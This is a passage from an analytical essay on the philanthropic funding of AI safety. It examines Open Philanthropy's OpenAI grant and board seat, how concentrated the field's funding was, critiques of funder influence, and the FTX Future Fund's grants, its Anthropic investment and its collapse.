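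Altman presented the change to Musk as modest. In a March 2019 email, he wrote that OpenAI had made it clear to investors "that they should never expect a profit", and he sent a summary of terms in which OpenAI advised them to think of an investment as a donation. Courthouse News reported this from the lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's original mission.

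The restructuring also made Karnofsky's seat more important. The non-profit's board remained in charge of the for-profit business, so its directors now controlled a company that could grow far beyond what donations would have paid for. If Open Philanthropy wanted some influence over a leading AI developer, the seat was more useful in 2019 than at the time of the grant.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz considered whether the grant had helped to create this company. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit arm before 2019. The original backers might also have given more.

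Moskovitz is right that the grant didn't create OpenAI, which had already been running for more than a year. His critics were more worried that the money had made OpenAI faster or stronger. One of them compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investment. A lab that can afford 100 draws has a 63% chance of at least one success. An extra $30 million pays for 30 more draws and raises the chance to 73%. If the lab could already afford 1,000 draws, the extra money would make almost no difference.

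The numbers are invented, but they show why the size of OpenAI's other funding matters. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. OpenAI would have needed to raise only about $30 million more to keep going, and could have done so without a spectacular result. While on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, he had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and the smaller milestones. In principle OpenAI could also have asked its original backers for more of the $1 billion they had pledged.

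Moskovitz had a personal reason to believe that his money hadn't sped up a dangerous technology. He said he hoped it had even slowed progress, but gave no evidence that it had. His account of how OpenAI could have replaced the money is plausible, though, and his critics had no inside information to contradict it. The grant probably gave OpenAI more time before it had to seek investors, but nobody has shown how much that changed the pace of AI research.

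### What the seat achieved

Open Philanthropy lost its seat when Karnofsky left the board in 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei had helped to launch Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disclosed his relationship with her in 2017.

In *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, users noticed that OpenAI's website had stopped listing Karnofsky as a board member and had added Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee. One guessed that he had agreed to let her replace him. Another pointed out that the grant had only been for three years, so the seat may never have been meant to last longer.

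In November 2023 the board, which included Toner, dismissed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Some critics in the AI safety community saw this as proof that the grant had been a mistake. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence over OpenAI's governance, but safety-minded directors failed when they tried to use the board's greatest power. One critic calculated that $30 million could have paid for an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at 2017 costs.

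Others thought this judgement relied too much on hindsight. While the outcome was still uncertain, prediction market bettors thought Altman might well stay out. Had he done so, the same critics might have called the grant a success. Moskovitz took the episode as evidence that it is very hard to remove a powerful person without a "smoking gun". Some thought that buying the seat had been reasonable and that the mistake was losing it, since people worried about AI risk held about half of the board's seats at the start of 2023 and none a year later.

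Critics also took up Hoffman's worry about endorsement. They argued that Open Philanthropy's support had helped OpenAI look safer than it was and had encouraged people from effective altruism to work there. Their evidence was mostly their own impressions from conferences and job boards. One defender of the grant agreed that such recruits had sped OpenAI up a lot, perhaps by six months to three years, and thought their labour mattered far more than the $30 million, but he didn't think the grant was why most of them had joined. His estimate was also a guess. Critics could look for evidence that the grant gave OpenAI legitimacy in the reasons its early safety staff gave for taking their jobs.

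### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. The decision would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy planned to track whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, whether the two organisations agreed about the main risks, and whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought.

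Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, at a time when many people would have found the idea odd. OpenAI has since become one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and its research has remained at the frontier.

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview published in January 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that the grant had done harm. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad if nothing else changes. But he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, calling that "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

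He defended the grant separately, because much of its purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones. He knew more than almost anyone about what had happened on the board, but he was judging his own decision and work as a director. In the interview, he didn't name a decision that his presence had changed.

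The public evidence on whether the two organisations agreed about risk is indirect. Karnofsky said in the same interview that OpenAI was interested in many of the issues that worried him. Yet Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to start a competitor, and a former Open Philanthropy employee later voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive. None of the three was speaking for Open Philanthropy, but their actions suggest serious disagreement among people who had been close to the original partnership.

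The public still knows least about whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. A LessWrong user asked this in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* and got no answers. When the same question appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz replied that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove what any one director has changed. Another user recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement.

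In 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had become less positive about unusual governance structures for AI companies. He had once been keen on them, partly because so few other ways of reducing the risk had looked solid, but he had since seen how they could go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He still thought they were worth experimenting with. He was speaking about governance structures in general, so his answer doesn't show whether he would make the 2017 grant again.

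## Dependence on one funder before FTX

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which is unusual for a foundation. Most of its other AI grants between 2017 and 2021 went to students, university groups and think tanks, and many were meant to build the field. By 2021 someone could hear about AI safety, train in it and work in it at organisations that all received money from Open Philanthropy. Critics inside and outside effective altruism began to ask whether people in that position could disagree with their funder.

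### Fellowships, university groups and career advice

The Open Phil AI Fellowship offered doctoral students in machine learning a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus tuition and fees, for up to five years. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) advertised it to a mailing list for women in machine learning.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Support promised | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1.245M | Open Philanthropy |
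| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2.325M | Good Ventures |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2.3M | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1.0M | Open Philanthropy |

The four classes together had 29 students and about $6.9 million in funding. Roughly one applicant in 40 succeeded. According to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, the judges looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of research. Because of the last criterion, a brilliant student who thought such work premature would have been a weak candidate.

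Once chosen, fellows had what Open Philanthropy called a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable, so the funder had the most influence when it selected them. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave about $159,000 to two AI researchers, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". "Value-aligned" is effective altruism's term for people who share the movement's goals. This is direct evidence for the selection claim, because the funder said it wanted to support people with shared values as well as ability.

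The fellows probably depended on the money less than others in the field did. Good machine learning students could usually find support from a university or a technology company, and Bergal encouraged students who already had funding to apply if they liked the fellowship's mission and community.

Other grants went to the professors who would train such students. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1.5 million for Percy Liang's research group, partly to "build a pipeline for younger researchers", according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. A professor like Liang could raise money elsewhere more easily than a student whose post the grant paid for.

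Some of the money went to organizations that reached people before they had chosen a career. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $4.8 million to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and $2.8 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local and student groups. Neither grant was only for AI, but a student who joined one of these groups might hear that AI safety was among the most important things to work on, then apply for a fellowship funded by the same donors.

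Helen Toner's career shows how closely connected these organisations were. She worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, studied China's AI industry as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, then moved to a new think tank at Georgetown University. In 2021 she joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy had funded all three organisations she went to. She was well qualified for these jobs, and some people in a small field will always move between its few employers. Still, anyone who followed the same route and fell out with the funder would have had few other places to work.

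### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Georgetown think tank was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy paid $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, nearly twice what it had promised OpenAI. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that governments would probably face growing demands to act on AI, and that national security officials tended to equate being ahead in technology with being safe. CSET was meant to give them better advice and train people for policy jobs.

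Open Philanthropy added $8 million and then $38.9 million in 2021, bringing its total to about $102 million. CSET reported the last round as $42 million and said it took the centre's funding from all sources past $100 million. Nearly all the centre's early money therefore came from one funder. Open Philanthropy usually avoided this, but it thought a new centre needed a long commitment. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

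Many of Open Philanthropy's other policy grants created no such dependence. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. The recipients included large, well-established organizations such as the RAND Corporation, the World Economic Forum and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. RAND would carry on without its grant, even if the funded project might end.

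Open Philanthropy's case for CSET drew partly on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. A footnote disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded outreach about the report. Danzig had authority of his own, so there is little reason to think the money produced his opinions. But a funder that supports much of a field can easily end up citing work it helped to spread.

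A critic could make the legitimacy claim about CSET too. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because people in defence and intelligence considered him credible, and his reputation could make officials more likely to accept the funder's worries about AI. The interest claim is harder to support. Open Philanthropy listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might attract regulation too early, which could do harm. A donor who wanted regulation to hold back a company's rivals would be unlikely to worry about that, although an investor who wanted no regulation might.

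### How much of the money came from Open Philanthropy

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives the most useful estimate for this period, putting effective altruism's spending on AI risk at about $40 million a year in 2019. 80,000 Hours averaged the grants in Open Philanthropy's database from 2017 to 2019, because the funder often pays for three years or more at once and its annual totals vary a lot. It then added a guess for other donors. After a rough tally of the medium-sized ones, it assumed that they gave $30 million a year to AI, other long-term causes and the movement itself, and it used its impressions to divide the money among these causes. It called the guess "especially uncertain" and hadn't checked its figures with the people involved.

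80,000 Hours didn't calculate Open Philanthropy's share of the AI money, but the two largest grants give a lower limit. Spread over the three years, OpenAI's $30 million and CSET's $55 million come to about $28 million a year, or 70% of the $40 million, before counting Open Philanthropy's other AI grants. This assumes that 80,000 Hours included both grants in full, which is likely but uncertain because it made some "minor adjustments" to the database figures.

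This share may overstate how much a typical researcher relied on Open Philanthropy. The field outside OpenAI and CSET had roughly $12 million a year, and other donors provided a larger part of that than of the total.

The estimate also leaves out safety work that AI companies paid for themselves. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led OpenAI's own safety team at different times. Adding the salaries of such teams would reduce Open Philanthropy's share of all spending on AI safety. 80,000 Hours also excluded donors who didn't give in the name of effective altruism, so its total would omit a government grant for making machine learning more reliable, even if the results were useful for safety.

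Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the main grantmaker for work on extreme risks from AI. They report that its programme began in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. That averages about $41 million a year.

Open Philanthropy often funded even the organisations that might have provided an outside view. 80,000 Hours was one of them, although its estimate relied mainly on a database that anyone could check. The Future of Life Institute was another, receiving between $100,000 and $250,000 in general support every year from 2017 to 2020.

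AI safety depended on Open Philanthropy more than the reverse. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $200 million in grants across all its causes in 2019, so it could have stopped funding AI and still had plenty of other work to support. Across effective altruism as a whole, 80,000 Hours estimated that AI received about 10% of the money and global health 44%. Dylan Matthews's fear in 2015 that the movement was turning into a fund for computer science had not come true in its spending. But in a 2019 survey of the movement's most committed members, AI was the most common area of work, at 18%, while only 6% worked on global poverty.

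Concentrated funding matters more in AI safety than in many other fields because results are hard to measure. Campos and Schiff compare it with environmental work, where a donor can count wildlife or test the water. Nobody can observe how many AI catastrophes a grant prevented, so grantmakers use indirect signs of success, and their choice of signs depends on what they already believe about AI. Campos and Schiff conclude that the money let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. Mistakes in those preferences might take years to discover.

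In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $2.65 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was much more pessimistic about making advanced AI safe than the circle around Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not fund only people who agreed with it, though the grant was about a twentieth the size of CSET's first.

### Cremer and Kemp's warning

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method and was dominated by one school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". On their account, this approach measures a catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential and assumes that fulfilling this potential requires advanced technology. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might define that potential differently,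 and might not think a future without industry so terrible.

The paper's main example of how such values affect practical advice was differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Its supporters often assume that nobody can stop technological progress altogether. Cremer and Kemp asked why adjusting the speed of many technologies around the world should be easier than banning a few. They also thought some conclusions of the dominant approach could increase the risk of catastrophe.

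Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the published paper was the 28th version and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Some helped generously. Others, "often senior scholars within the field", privately warned the authors that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some of these people tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders.

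Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She complained that the fear did harm either way. She thought letting a few wealthy donors and their advisers direct a whole field was bad for knowledge "at best and corruption at worst". Other members of the movement had thanked her for the paper and said they wouldn't have dared to write it.

This version of the selection claim requires no action by the donor. Researchers who believe that a funder will punish criticism may withhold it even when the funder would have welcomed it. The evidence for such self-censorship is Cremer's report of private conversations with people she didn't name, so outsiders can't judge how common it was. One commenter asked whether anyone had actually threatened to withdraw funding and what "tried to prevent" meant. But scholars afraid of losing their income were unlikely to repeat the warning in public,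 so a lack of named witnesses is what one would expect if Cremer was right.

Funders replied quickly. One, whom others called Nick, said such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions. Another commenter agreed and wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". A commenter called Will, evidently William MacAskill, offered to help find money for detailed critiques of effective altruism and longtermism. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the organization was also interested in funding such critiques.

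These statements make deliberate retaliation less likely, since a funder who broke such a public promise would look very bad. But a grant to someone who had already attacked the funder's ideas would be stronger evidence than an offer about the future. A promise also could do little to reassure a rejected applicant who didn't know why they were rejected and might still suspect that criticism had played a part.

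Several readers thought the paper was weak. One complained that it tried to cover too much, often asserted its case with only a citation or two, and ignored the obvious difficulty of giving future generations a vote. This reader agreed that nobody should lose funding for challenging a dominant view, but thought it fair to lose funding for challenging it badly. The reader also saw a problem with this rule, since the people judging the quality of a criticism usually hold the view it attacks.

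Readers also argued about whether a donor may insist that applicants agree with it. One pointed out that nobody objects when an animal rights foundation prefers applicants who care about animals. Another replied that research is meant to find the truth, and that a test of shared values can gradually become a test of shared conclusions. A foundation might start by asking only that researchers think animals matter morally, which would be easy to defend, and end up favouring those who also support its preferred kind of reform. An AI safety funder might likewise start by asking applicants to take the risks seriously, then come to prefer those who also accept its theory of how to reduce them.

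### Torres on longtermism and its billionaires

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once supported longtermism, put more emphasis on the donors' wealth in essays published in 2021. Torres linked longtermism to billionaire donors and argued that its concern for enormous numbers of future people could make present suffering look unimportant. This ethical argument does not depend on longtermists having money, but the donors mattered because they gave the idea influence.

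Rich technologists did have connections to the early field. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then the institute's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Thiel thus funded both warnings about advanced AI and attempts to build it, as Musk did a few years later.

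These facts give the claim of self-interest some basis, because Thiel got an investment opportunity through people he supported. They don't show that he supported them in the hope of getting one.

Both critiques appeared before FTX collapsed. Cremer and Kemp relied almost entirely on the selection claim, and Torres's argument about billionaires combined that claim with suspicion of the donors' interests. Neither critique depended on the taint claim, because the objection to Open Philanthropy's role would have applied even if every donor had behaved perfectly.

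### Whether a neglected field could have had more funders

The most natural defence of Open Philanthropy is that some funder had to be first. Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz chose causes partly by asking how few other people were working on them. A donor who follows this rule will often be the largest funder in a field, because it will choose fields that have little money. Open Philanthropy also thought there were "understandable reasons" why few people shared its interest in the long-term governance of AI, since the problems were speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon.

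This explains how the concentration arose and shows that Open Philanthropy didn't push other donors out. It doesn't address Cremer's worry about how concentration affects researchers. If only one funder will pay for work on a subject, a researcher who loses that funder's confidence may have to leave the subject.

Open Philanthropy could also point out that it published its reasons for making grants. The CSET write-up is detailed and includes the funder's doubts, though CSET's staff reviewed it before publication. Many smaller grants got much less explanation. In December 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy described a $246,564 grant for a policy fellowship at Georgetown in little more than a sentence. The published write-ups also did not let critics see the proposals the funder had turned down.

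Applicants' other options depended on their work. Machine learning researchers could turn to universities and companies, and a former intelligence official at CSET could return to government. People who wrote about existential risk in general, as Cremer and Kemp did, had far fewer options. Even when there were two funders, they didn't always decide separately. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute later split the cost of some fellowships equally.

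Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, make funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members more control over the money. She also wanted organisations to rely less on technology billionaires. The FTX Future Fund, which opened a few weeks later, gave researchers another large funder, but its money also came from a billionaire.

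## The FTX Future Fund: how the money was given and what the collapse undid

The newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) pointed out that the FTX Future Fund's planned giving would put it at a similar level to Open Philanthropy.

Nick Beckstead, the FTX Future Fund's chief executive, had come from Open Philanthropy, and the fund copied Open Philanthropy's 10% limit on university overheads. The fund's launch post (FTX Future Fund, 2022) names three other team members: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, whom journalists later described as an adviser. Avital Balwit had joined by the summer, bringing the staff to about five.

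### Three routes to a grant

The fund opened applications on 28 February and gave people three weeks to apply. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, or 4%. The 2015 call had funded about one applicant in eight.

For the regranting programme, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. At least 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. By mid-June, regrantors had used about $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants.

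The fund's staff also found projects themselves. They made only 25 of these grants and investments, but the sums were much larger.

| Route, to mid-June 2022 | Grants and investments | Total | Number for AI | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | About $5M |
| All routes | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

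The amounts are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Effective altruism itself received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund's total had reached $160 million by 1 September.

One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. If the fund counted this under AI, it was nearly half of what regrantors gave to AI. Many of the other awards were small. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly in AI safety. AI Impacts got up to $250,000 to repeat a survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people. A $50,000 award paid for prizes in a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine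 learning conference, to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain hidden conditions.

A regrantor also committed $100,000 to prizes for critiques of effective altruism, a few months after Cremer and Kemp warned that critics feared losing their funding. The commitment went further than the promises other funders had made in reply to Cremer.

### What speed did to the vetting

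The fund's staff usually approved regrantors' recommendations within 72 hours. Their default was to approve unless screening turned up a problem, so the regrantor was the main judge of whether a project was any good.

The fund's speed sometimes made a difference. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund agreed within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm.

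The fund thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. Its staff might have refused the rest, worth roughly $6 million. These were the programme's most useful grants if regrantors knew their subjects better than the staff did, because they would not have been made any other way. Otherwise, they were the grants most in need of a second opinion.

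The fund also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants. Paying for volume gave them a reason to spend. The fund judged quality partly by whether it later supported the same projects itself, so regrantors could earn more by guessing what its staff would like.

The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who had argued with Hoffman about the OpenAI grant, received a regrant to find or train research analysts. She wrote in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that regrantors acted on their own initiative, "with some but not much oversight from FTX".

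Regranting complicates the selection claim. The fund said it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the opportunities it funded this way, and it thought the programme brought in a wider range of viewpoints. But it designed the programme around "people who share our values". More than 100 such people will know many more candidates than a staff of five, though they may still reject the same kinds of project the staff would.

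The biggest potential conflicts of interest involved the staff. The fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers, and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead had been a trustee in 2015. Together these awards exceeded the fund's total for AI in June. Advisers to a charity have a reason to think well of it, even if they don't profit from its grants.

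### The investment in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation bought shares in Anthropic. The company raised $580 million in April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Bankman-Fried led the round, and Anthropic's list of investors also included Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of the associates who had contributed to the FTX Foundation, and Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference.

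About $500 million of the $580 million came from FTX. Unlike a grant, the investment gave FTX Anthropic shares that it could sell. The Future Fund also made a few investments, including $1 million in the prediction market company Manifold Markets, so some of its 262 awards weren't gifts. But the Anthropic investment can't have been one of the 262, because together they totaled only $132 million.

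In December 2022 the New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, breaks this down into $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. About 94% of the total was a single investment in a company that both builds advanced AI and studies its dangers. The $30 million is higher than the $20 million in the June update, but the fund kept making grants over the summer, which could easily explain the difference.

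The claim that Bankman-Fried had a financial interest in AI safety research has some basis in fact. His company had invested about 17 times as much in Anthropic as his fund had promised to AI safety, and he might have gained if the funded research had made Anthropic's products more trustworthy. But regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants in the June count, and they had no obvious reason to protect his shares.

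### A prize for changing the fund's mind

On 23 September 2022 the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) thought it "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". They also thought they might be spending too little on AI or funding work on the wrong problems. Learning whether they were wrong could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

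The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead gave his own probabilities for three propositions, and anyone whose analysis changed one of those probabilities enough would win $500,000.

| Proposition | Starting probability | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|
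| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will kill humanity or drastically limit its future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund would pay $1.5 million for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for the best standard critique of its position on any of the three questions, even if the critique did not persuade it.

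Few donors offer strangers this much money to argue that their donations are being wasted, which is evidence that the fund wanted more than agreement. But the fund planned to judge the entries itself, relying partly on people it trusted to pick out those that deserved serious attention. It acknowledged that entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI could admit this was a mistake.

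To reassure them, the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant could receive $200,000 or more. The panel couldn't make the fund change its grants.

The contest was due to close on 23 December, six weeks after the collapse. Beckstead later wrote that payment was very unlikely and encouraged people to save their entries for a contest at Open Philanthropy. That contest offered six winners a total of $225,000, less than half of a single $500,000 prize from FTX. It received 135 submissions.

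### Questions about the donor before November 2022

The fund's staff worked for a foundation that Bankman-Fried paid for, so any independent check on him had to come from elsewhere. University administrators made some of the first attempts, because they needed basic facts about the foundation before they could accept its money. An administrator at Berkeley asked under the fund's launch post for the foundation's address and its charitable status in the Bahamas. The University of California, Irvine, reported that it had been "unable to confirm" that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. One reader thought the missing information was preventing some institutions from applying.

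The administrators were making routine checks and weren't accusing the foundation of anything. Other public comments were about how the fund chose and reported its grants. One reader feared that a small team judging many short proposals in a hurry would favour famous people and elite institutions. Another noticed that a $470,000 grant to the group Charity Entrepreneurship had disappeared from the fund's website since the end of August, and asked what had happened to it.

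Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on problems such as poverty and disease, went further. The fund offered it $7.5 million, but its trustees turned the money down after due diligence and other checks. Its director, Max Roser, didn't tell Kahn what they had found. Still, the refusal shows that a recipient could investigate the donor and refuse even a large sum.

Some people in effective altruism had more specific doubts about Bankman-Fried, which they mostly shared in private. These came out in comments under the resignation letter that Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues posted in November. Many early employees had left his trading firm, Alameda Research, together in 2018. Kerry Vaughan, who once worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported that friends had complained of reckless risks, poor control over money and a failure to keep investors' money separate from Alameda's.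 One of those who left disputed parts of this account and wrote that "there's no elaborate conspiracy". Another said he had told at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, though he expected they had taken it as exaggeration.

He had also heard that others had warned leaders of the movement, but he didn't name the people involved or say what the warnings were. Vaughan said he wasn't accusing the fund's staff of knowing about fraud. Another commenter said almost everyone he had talked to thought Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, and that they had asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation. None of them had expected large-scale fraud.

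That commenter's organisation, Lightcone, had accepted a Future Fund grant anyway. He said he was willing to take money from people he considered immoral, and that using Bankman-Fried's money left more of the other funders' money for better purposes. He also expected the grant to come with more freedom. But he chose a different lender for a property purchase, partly because he didn't want a long-term relationship with FTX.

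His reasoning works if the worst thing about a donor is bad character, but it overlooks the possibility that the money belongs to other people. Another commenter suggested that recipients state their reservations publicly when they accept a grant, so that taking the money doesn't look like an endorsement. If Lightcone had done this, other applicants would have known about its doubts in time to act on them.

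Cryptocurrency donors had caused trouble for the movement before. Vaughan wrote that MacAskill had courted Ben Delo, a co-founder of the trading platform BitMEX, who gave to several effective altruist causes. US prosecutors charged Delo in October 2020 over weak safeguards against money laundering, and he pleaded guilty in 2022. According to Vaughan, MacAskill stopped talking about Delo as a donor but continued to promote Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had also tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried.

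### The collapse

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda. Customers hurried to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of the money. Within days FTX, an exchange that had been worth about $30 billion, was in bankruptcy.

*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. In their letter they said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded them. The next day, MacAskill admitted that FTX had gained goodwill from its association with his ideas. He wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." His admission is unusually good evidence that this association lent FTX legitimacy, because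 he was one of the people whose reputation had helped the donor.

Grantees still waiting for money had little prospect of getting it, and those already paid worried about clawbacks. In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, Kahn (2022) thought disillusionment with effective altruism might also discourage talented students from entering AI safety.

In November 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of seven counts of fraud and money laundering, as Blank and Hadley report in *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years*. Because of the fraud, people who accepted FTX's grants in good faith might have been spending the savings of customers who had never agreed to donate them. The fraud revealed very little about the quality of the grantees' work, which other researchers could still check.

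### Returning the money

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the center said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it could find a responsible way to return it, and by 2024 it had paid the estate the full sum, less legal and administrative costs.

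The centre called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would never have started without FTX. A student who had spent a small grant on a summer's rent might have had nothing left to return.

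Open Philanthropy, one of those other supporters, recommended a grant of exactly $1.25 million to the centre. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* dates the grant to November 2022. Open Philanthropy described it as general support following an earlier grant in March and didn't mention FTX, so the matching amount may be a coincidence. Either way, the centre had replaced its FTX money with support from the field's dominant donor.

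By the time of Bankman-Fried's trial, the estate was also trying to recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers*.

Organisations outside AI safety had to make similar decisions. Bankman-Fried's family foundation, which was separate from the Future Fund, had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics. ProPublica received $1.6 million, then ended the arrangement and promised to return the money (ProPublica, 2022). It did not reach an agreement with the FTX estate until November 2023, because it had to wait until it was clear who should get the money. Stanford also promised to return its gifts from FTX, which were largely for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

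FTX's shares in Anthropic were worth far more to its creditors than any of these repayments. A judge approved the sale of the shares in February 2024, and the estate planned to repay creditors with the proceeds, according to Unchained. In March it sold two-thirds of the stake to about two dozen investors for $880 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*. It later sold the rest for $452 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

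The two sales raised about $1.33 billion, more than two and a half times the $500 million FTX had paid for the whole stake. The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, also spent $500 million, but for only part of the stake.

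## How critics changed the argument after the FTX collapse

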